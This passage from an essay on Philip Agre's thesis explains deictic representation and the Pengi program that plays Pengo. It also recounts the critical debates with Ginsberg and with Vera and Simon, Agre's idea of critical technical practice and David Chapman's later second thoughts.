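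*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) had given a first account of the program that illustrates the idea. At the time, they used the term "indexical-functional". In Marick's podcast *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain*, Chapman recalled suggesting the shorter term "deictic", which linguists use for expressions like "this" and "now".

The deictic scheme avoids variables. Suppose a program learns on Monday to refill an empty cup, which it records as CUP-37. On Tuesday the cup is CUP-38. To reuse the lesson, the program needs a general rule about any cup x and a mechanism that sets x to CUP-38. A fixed network of gates cannot easily do this, because it would need a connection for every value x might take, and the number of cups is unlimited. In a deictic scheme, Monday's gate has the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty as its reason. On Tuesday the same wire comes IN for a different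 cup, and the same gate works. The agent never distinguished the two cups, so it does not have to generalise from one to the other. Agre calls this passive abstraction.

The same change would let a gate about the-block-I-am-moving work for both B and F. It would also make arbitrary choices easier, since an agent that attends to only a few things can often take the first suitable one it notices.

Passive abstraction has a drawback, which Agre illustrates with a mistake of his own. Sitting outside a café, he put his coffee mug on his newspaper to stop it blowing away. A little later he picked up the mug to drink, and the newspaper began to blow away. The mug was both the-cup-I-am-drinking-from and the paperweight, but nothing connected the two roles. He suggests that people learn to notice the coincidence after a mishap like this. But a designer who adds a connection for each such case may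 need a great many of them. *Pronomes in Behavior Nets*, which discusses a related architecture without variables, reports that the number of modules can become prohibitive when a single action has many different uses.

### Pengi

Pengi is a program that plays Pengo, an arcade video game that Chapman rebuilt from memory, according to Marick's interview. The program was Chapman's idea and mostly his work, and Agre says he took a while to accept it. The two would have preferred to simulate making breakfast but could not do so realistically.

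The player steers a penguin around a screen full of ice cubes and bees. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it at close range or by kicking an ice cube into it. The penguin can kill bees only by kicking cubes at them. A kicked cube slides until it hits something, and if it hits another cube, it stops. The bees drift toward the penguin but change direction at random every few seconds, so a detailed plan seldom stays useful for long.

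Pengi's central system, which chooses the moves, consists of several hundred logic gates. It has no memory of its own, but it can use the visual system's answers from the previous tick. The visual system follows Shimon Ullman's theory that people answer questions about a scene by combining a small set of basic visual operations into "visual routines". Pengi has about twenty such operations. One finds a bee near a given point, and others check whether two things are in line or whether the space between them is clear.

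Many of these operations use Pengi's six markers, which work like fingers kept on parts of the picture. A marker on a moving object follows it, so the program can return to a bee without having a name for it. The markers also hold most of Pengi's memory, because their positions indicate what it was doing a moment ago.

Agre works through a simple attack in which a bee and an ice cube are in the same row, with clear space between them, and the penguin is lower down on the far side of the cube. Pengi keeps one marker on the penguin throughout the game and a second on the bee that currently matters most. It moves a third among nearby moving objects in case another bee becomes more important, and a fourth among nearby cubes until it finds a usable projectile. The cube must be stationary and have a clear path to the bee. Pengi also rejects a cube if the bee is heading toward it and is closer to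 it than the penguin is, since the bee might kick it first.

Once a cube passes, the gates compare the positions of the markers. They propose moving up while the penguin is out of line with the cube, running toward the cube when the two are in line, and kicking it when the penguin is next to it. Proposals and objections compete much as they did in the running-argument program. The circuit doesn't keep track of which step comes next. If the bee flies out of line, the attack stops, and if a more dangerous bee approaches, the second marker moves to it and the penguin deals with that one.

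Pengi's best trick is to hit a bee with two kicks when no cube is in line with it. The first kick slides a cube until it stops against another, in a position from which a second kick will send it into the bee. To predict where the cube will stop, Pengi uses a visual operation that starts at the cube, moves across the empty space and marks whatever the cube would hit. Pengi makes the second kick because it detects a cube lined up with a bee, not because the kick is the next step in a Plan, so it would do the same if the cube had got there some other way.

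The hardest part of building Pengi was sharing the visual operations, because several parts of the circuit often needed the same one at once. Chapman and Agre set priorities by hand and sometimes duplicated an operation when they could not find a good way to share it.

Agre judged that Pengi played slightly better than he did, winning from time to time, and called it a relative beginner, but he gives no scores. Chapman told Marick that it could track more moving objects than people can but played much less well than a reasonably competent person. Agre and Chapman had planned to give it many more tactics, but Agre was under pressure to finish his thesis and Chapman wanted to take the research in another direction. *Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman 1989) also applied markers to a blocks world, where a circuit of 152 gates copied a stack in a scene of 45 blocks. This supports Agre's diagnosis,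 since the circuit dealt only with the few blocks its markers were on and did not need a gate for each block.

### Objections and replies

Agre answers the questions that technical audiences usually asked about Pengi. Some people suggested that its network of gates was itself a Plan. Agre replies that this makes the word so broad that it is almost useless, and he is right that the circuit contains no sequence of steps. But he and Chapman had foreseen the two-kick trick and designed the gates to produce it, so the programmers supplied much of the foresight that a planner would have to compute. Agre acknowledges this when he answers the related objection that Pengi cannot look ahead. He says it does look ahead, partly through the visual operation that predicts where a cube will stop, and partly because its tactics reflect its builders' knowledge of what tends to happen next.

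Others asked whether markers were just variables under another name. Agre answers that a variable relates two things inside a machine, while a marker relates the agent to something in the world. The difference is real, because a marker stays on a bee by following it across the screen. But most of Pengi's visual operations take a marker as an input, and the same marker can be on different bees at different times, so markers serve partly as variables, though there are only six of them. Pengi shows that the central system can do without general machinery for matching variables to objects, provided the visual system can keep track of a few things at a time.

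A player might also need to follow one especially dangerous bee among many identical ones. Agre predicts that readers who try this in a video game will fail. In ordinary life, he says, people mark such an object or put it in a special place. He accepts that people sometimes need proper names but regards them as part of language, which an agent could use alongside deictic representation. Chapman (1990), in *Vision, Instruction, and Action*, took a step toward this with Sonja, a program that plays another game at the level of a competent beginner. If a human adviser tells Sonja to go in and get the amulet, it searches the scene for the amulet that fits the instruction.

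Agre's claim that everyday life is benign fits awkwardly with a game about killing bees. He calls the violence unfortunate but notes that the ice cubes mostly stay put, the rules never change, and the bees do not study the player's habits. A real enemy would exploit the gaps in how Pengi represents its world.

### From Pengo to breakfast

Agre says that Pengi's ability to play Pengo "certainly proves nothing about making breakfast", and he offers the program as an illustration of ideas he had reached by watching everyday activity. Pengi can also support a somewhat stronger conclusion, Agre's earlier point that organised behaviour does not prove the presence of a Plan. It pursues goals that take several steps in a scene that keeps changing, without building a Plan or a full model of the scene. People may still work differently, since different machinery can produce similar behaviour.

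The game also leaves out much of what makes working in a kitchen difficult. Pengi can see the whole board at once, whereas a cook has to remember what is in the refrigerator. Pengi's vision is also simulated. The program gets the results of its visual operations from the game's data, so it doesn't have to recognise a bee in an image.

Pengi does not learn. Its builders fixed the gates in advance and did not try to model transfer. Agre expected deictic representation to make transfer work where it had failed in blocks world, because a gate would then apply to any object in the same role. But neither of his programs combined deictic representation with a growing dependency network.

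*The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well* (Finney, Gardiol and Oates, 2013) later tested deictic representation in programs that learn by trial and error. The programs had to uncover and pick up a green block in a simulated blocks world. One version received a name for every block, so it had about ten billion possible observations even in the smaller of two worlds. The deictic version had only 512, however many blocks there were. The researchers expected it to learn faster for this reason, but it learned worse, and adding another block widened the gap.

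A program that attends to one block cannot see most of the others, and a random exploratory move can shift its attention and make it lose its place. When Finney and colleagues changed the pick-up action so that it always took the top block of the stack, the deictic programs learned at least as fast on average as the one with names. The experiment did not use Agre's dependency network, so it does not directly test his theory of transfer. But it shows that dropping names can create a new problem for a learner, which has to find out where to direct its attention. Chapman and Agre had programmed this by hand in Pengi.

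## Reception and the path to Computation and Human Experience

Two published disputes about this work centred on Pengi. One was about whether a circuit can hold enough ready-made responses, and the other was about whether Pengi differed from ordinary AI at all. In both, the critics relied mainly on Agre and Chapman's short 1987 paper, not on the thesis.

### Ginsberg and the number of possible plans

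In *Universal Planning* (1989), Matthew Ginsberg argued against the proposal that designers work out in advance what an agent should do in every possible situation. Marcel Schoppers, another planning researcher, had called the result a universal plan. An agent with such a plan reads its sensors, looks up its situation and acts. Ginsberg classed Pengi as an approximate universal plan because its gates select an action immediately, but not always a good one.

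Ginsberg argues mainly by comparing the number of possible universal plans with the number of circuits that could implement them. Suppose an agent has n on-off sensors and one optional action. If every combination of readings is possible, there are 2ⁿ situations. Each allows two responses, so the number of universal plans is 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. A circuit of g gates can take at most 16ᵍ(g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹ forms, because there are 16 types of two-input gate and each connection can start from any gate or sensor. There are enough circuits for all the plans only if g grows roughly as fast as 2ⁿ. With 20 sensors a typical plan would need about 31,000 gates, and with 30 sensors about 20 million. Ginsberg's example is stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", where a universal plan must cover more than 362,880 arrangements.

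Chapman replied in the same issue of *AI Magazine* that the count applies to arbitrary functions, and that it would also prove vision impossible, since an image has so many pixels. Real tasks have structure that a designer can exploit. Ginsberg had nearly admitted this. He noted that a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates, and he exempted it only because of an intuition that people manage to figure things out in a fairly predictable world. Chapman added that Pengi's markers record some of what has happened, so the same sensor readings can lead to different actions, which Ginsberg's definition of a universal plan does not allow.

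Chapman's blocks-world program, Blockhead, shows what he meant by structure. To copy a stack, it finds the bottom by putting a marker on any block, moving the marker down to the table, and jumping it rightward until there are no more blocks. It then looks for another block with the same letter, moves whatever is on top of that block to the table, and starts the copy. The first marker goes up one block and the process repeats. Chapman's 45 blocks allowed about 10⁵⁶ configurations, but Blockhead never has to distinguish them, because it doesn't matter which blocks are in the way.

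Ginsberg had already objected to Nils Nilsson's earlier solution, which used sensors designed only for this problem, including one that reported how much of the word was finished. Most of Blockhead's visual operations are more general than that, though it reads the letters directly from the simulation's data. The count is also a weak objection to running arguments, because a dependency network stores conclusions only for situations the agent has encountered.

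Ginsberg's other objection is harder to answer. He accepted that something like Pengi could play a video game, but thought it unsuitable wherever an agent can do better by thinking longer. He imagined trying to stack two blocks while a baby keeps moving the first one. After a few attempts, a person might carry both blocks together or lock the baby in the bathroom. Pengi cannot devise new tactics like these. Chapman conceded that Pengi was specific to its game, did not improve with practice and could not detect some kinds of novelty. He hoped that making it able to learn skills would help with all three.

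In a rejoinder, *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg distinguished systems that specify an action for every situation from systems that mainly store the results of earlier planning. Agre's dependency network is closer to the second kind, although it stores reasoning rather than finished Plans. The thesis attributes this reasoning to a "source" of new thoughts, which it does not explain.

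### Vera and Simon on symbols

In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) defended the physical symbol system hypothesis against a loose group of researchers that included Suchman, Agre and Chapman. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had developed the hypothesis with Allen Newell. It holds that intelligence depends on physical symbol systems, which store patterns in memory and have processes that create, compare and change them. The system's senses produce some of these patterns, and others trigger its movements. A pattern is a symbol if it denotes something, meaning the system can use the pattern to access the thing or act on it.

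Vera and Simon argued that a Pengi expression such as the-bee-that-is-chasing-me is a symbol, even though it can denote different bees at different times. If that disqualified it, "this" and "she" would not be symbols either. They compared it to "the largest disk not on the goal peg", a description in an ordinary symbolic program for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They also argued that Pengi's markers must be internal representations, since they are not physically attached to the bees. Vera had also worked with Newell and Bonnie John on a model of an expert *Super Mario Bros. 3* player, built in Soar, a standard symbolic architecture. The model used descriptions such as "closest-enemy", much as Pengi does.

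By Vera and Simon's definition, Pengi is plainly symbolic, and the Mario program shows that a designer can use deictic descriptions without giving up conventional AI. But the definition is so broad that it is hard to think of a working agent that would fail it. Vera and Simon were willing to count even a nerve impulse in a fixed reflex as a symbol. In his reply, William Clancey (1993) titled the first section "Symbols inside and outside: A category error". He opened with Newell's 1980 remark that it is only a hypothesis that the symbols in such systems include the ones people use every day.

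Vera and Simon were answering people who said that situated agents need no representations, but Agre's thesis proposes a kind of representation. Chapman had encouraged the no-representation reading by writing that in concrete activity representation "mostly just gets in the way". The thesis's technical point, that a fixed circuit can do without machinery for binding variables, holds whether or not one calls the signals symbols. Vera and Simon's argument does weaken any suggestion that Pengi broke with AI altogether. *Situated cognition*, a later philosophical article, similarly credits them with rebutting many of their opponents' claims but finds that they overlooked an important reading of the arguments.

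Vera and Simon have a stronger argument about plans. Suchman had written that a canoeist who plans a route through rapids effectively abandons the plan once in the water. Vera and Simon replied that an expert's plan is a rough path, which the canoeist leaves to avoid a rock and then rejoins, and that its chief value is to reduce the number of emergencies. This counts against Agre's treatment of plans as peripheral, at least for dangerous activities. But it gives little support to the narrow notion of a Plan, since the canoeist still decides each stroke by looking at the water.

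### Agre's account of his attempt at reform

Agre later described the pattern behind such exchanges in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (Agre 1997). He observes that if someone writes a program and explains it in unfamiliar terms, other researchers will point out that it could equally be described as having knowledge or executing plans, and conclude that it is nothing new. A critic of AI's vocabulary therefore has to state the criticism in that vocabulary. The point applies well to the argument about symbols, but someone could also use it to defend a proposal that really isn't new. Agre sees this risk, and says that AI people who dismiss an innovation in this way will be right in some respects and wrong in others, and that sorting out which takes a great deal of work.

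Agre's distrust of AI's vocabulary grew out of his difficulty finding an original thesis topic as a graduate student. When he tried to study how machines learn concepts, every approach led him back to the published idea that the possible definitions of a concept form a mathematical lattice and that learning means moving through it. He later decided that this idea was inescapable only for someone who already accepted AI's ideas of concepts, evidence and learning. He also came to think that loosely defined words like "planning" make AI's results seem better than they are, because their everyday meaning makes a formal procedure sound like an achievement.

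Agre's notebooks on daily life took him away from these ideas, but his new concepts were so elaborate that few people besides Chapman would sit through an explanation. He read outside the field partly to find words that others already shared. Once he stopped translating Heidegger and Garfinkel into mechanisms, they gave him an established language for describing ordinary activity. In *The Archaeology of Knowledge*, the French philosopher Michel Foucault suggests asking whether two opposing schools belong to a single system of thought, and how that system arose, instead of judging between them. Agre applied this to behaviorism and the cognitive psychology that replaced it. He thinks he could take in the idea because Foucault's structural style was close to his own technical habits. The Hertz Foundation, whose purpose was to support military research, partly funded this reading.

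Agre had tried to read Heidegger's philosophy as a specification for a machine, and his colleagues then tried to read Agre's philosophy the same way. When they couldn't, they told him to write programs that solved problems better than anyone else's. That is a fair demand on someone who wants to change how people write programs, and Agre agrees that building things is a good way to learn, but he objects to making it the only test of his ideas. AI researchers make factual claims about how people know and learn, yet when a critic says they have misunderstood these things, many reply that the criticism is beside the point. Agre also blames himself, and says he must have caused bad feeling by pressing Heidegger on people who did not want to hear about him.

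He is just as critical of his own programs. Both Pengi and the blocks-world program, RA, view their worlds from directly above, as if from infinitely far away. Pengi has no body and therefore no real location, so anything on the screen might matter at any time. The game also has few of the stable arrangements that help a person keep track of things in a kitchen. Pengi could keep track of an individual bee only by following it across the screen, which Agre compares to RA's reliance on names. He concludes that Pengi was not the clear alternative he and Chapman had hoped for, though he still thinks both programs introduced useful methods. This is a substantial concession, because he had insisted in the thesis on the difference between a marker and a variable.

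Agre leaves it to others to say how far the reform succeeded. Research in what he calls the interactionist style had become an established approach within AI, but he and Chapman were only two of several people working on it. He attributes the Pengi paper's popularity partly to its timing. It appeared as American military planners were becoming interested in autonomous battlefield robots, and funding agencies and researchers soon agreed on the need for "autonomous agents" and "reactive planning". He can't tell whether the same shift influenced his own work. When he began, he expected to clear away AI's foundations and start again. By 1997 he no longer believed in revolutions of this kind, and thought a critic should judge a project by how seriously its researchers struggle with the difficulties its design creates.

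### What changed between the thesis and the book

In *Computation and Human Experience* (1997), Agre rebuilt the thesis around this lesson, though its technical core is still recognisable. Chapter 3 covers mentalism, interactionism, machinery and dynamics. Chapters 6, 7, 9 and 10 cover dependency networks and running arguments, from Part B of the thesis, including the blocks-world tests of transfer. Chapters 11 to 13 cover deictic representation and Pengi, from Part C. The book also keeps the Zen epigraph, in which Nansen tells Joshu that everyday life is the path and that trying to study it will take him far away from it.

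Agre's observations of daily life, prominent in Part A of the thesis, have no chapter of their own in *Computation and Human Experience*. A section of about six pages covers routines and leads into the account of dependency networks. In the retrospective essay, Agre says that he may someday write a treatise based on his great mass of anecdotes, so he evidently did not think the book was that treatise. Readers who want to know how he arrived at his ideas about activity still need the thesis.

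Both the thesis and Computation and Human Experience contrast the planning view with Agre's alternative. The thesis uses this contrast to introduce a theory of routine activity, and attributes the planning view's appeal to people's habit of talking about their problems. In the book's introduction, Agre credits this explanation to Heidegger and extends it into history. He writes that people notice objects mainly when something is broken or missing, and that philosophers turned this partial experience into a picture of life as a series of problems, which took its modern form in Descartes. The book thus uses the contrast as evidence about where AI's assumptions came from. Agre admits that it is hard to know how to evaluate Heidegger's argument and that it may be a just-so story, but he uses it to suggest where technical trouble might lie.

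The book adds a history of the ideas behind AI. Descartes had separated the mind from the physical world and made mathematics its favoured object of thought. After the Second World War, psychologists noticed that they could describe a device that aims a gun as pursuing a purpose. This linked the metaphor of purpose to the mathematics of feedback and to a machine that carried out that mathematics. Digital computers let researchers do the same with almost any mathematics. On Agre's account, the founders of AI kept Descartes's inward-looking mind but made it mathematical, and treated the mathematics as a specification for the brain. Agre devotes a chapter to metaphors in technical work because he thinks researchers inherit assumptions through them without noticing.

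Agre calls his remedy critical technical practice, meaning technical work in which people examine their own concepts and metaphors as part of the job. He reasons that a mistaken idea about human life will repeatedly produce the same kinds of technical trouble, and that a researcher who understands the mistake can recognise it as the cause. For example, when RA failed with renamed blocks, Agre questioned the use of names instead of adding a mechanism for generalising.

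Agre goes further and says that if an idea about people proves impracticable, one can tell from this that it is false. That inference is risky. A method may fail because computers are slow or because a programmer has not yet found the right trick, and a method that works well may still describe people poorly. The claim in the essay is more careful, since it leaves room for difficulties that are superficial and pass. Agre wrote the book both for engineers and for philosophers and social scientists, and he warned that each group would find some chapters tedious and others too compressed.

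### Chapman's second thoughts

On his website Meaningness, Chapman has given two rather different verdicts on his joint programme with Agre. He also republished there a paper that the two presented in 1986. In it they go beyond the thesis and try to explain abstract reasoning as a development of concrete activity. For example, they suggest that a person imagines a scene when one part of the brain feeds signals into the channels that normally carry sight.

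In a 2017 afterword, Chapman wrote that the movement had fizzled out about five years after the paper, mainly because those involved dropped the research for personal reasons, not because of intellectual flaws. He thought others had since rediscovered many of its ideas under labels such as "embodied" and "enactive" cognition, usually without knowing the earlier work. Some writers on embodied cognition did cite Pengi, however, and Marick decided to interview Chapman after noticing this.

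In 2022, Chapman came across an old letter from Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher whose reading of Heidegger had influenced him and Agre more than anything else. Dreyfus had told them that practically everything in the 1986 paper was wrong. Chapman now says that Dreyfus was entirely correct, and that it took him at least a few years to understand this. He does not say what the criticisms were, so it is unclear how many of them apply to the thesis, which deals with routine activity and does not try to derive abstract thought from it. But Chapman's later verdict is hard to reconcile with the afterword, since a paper that was mostly wrong did have intellectual flaws, whatever else ended the research.
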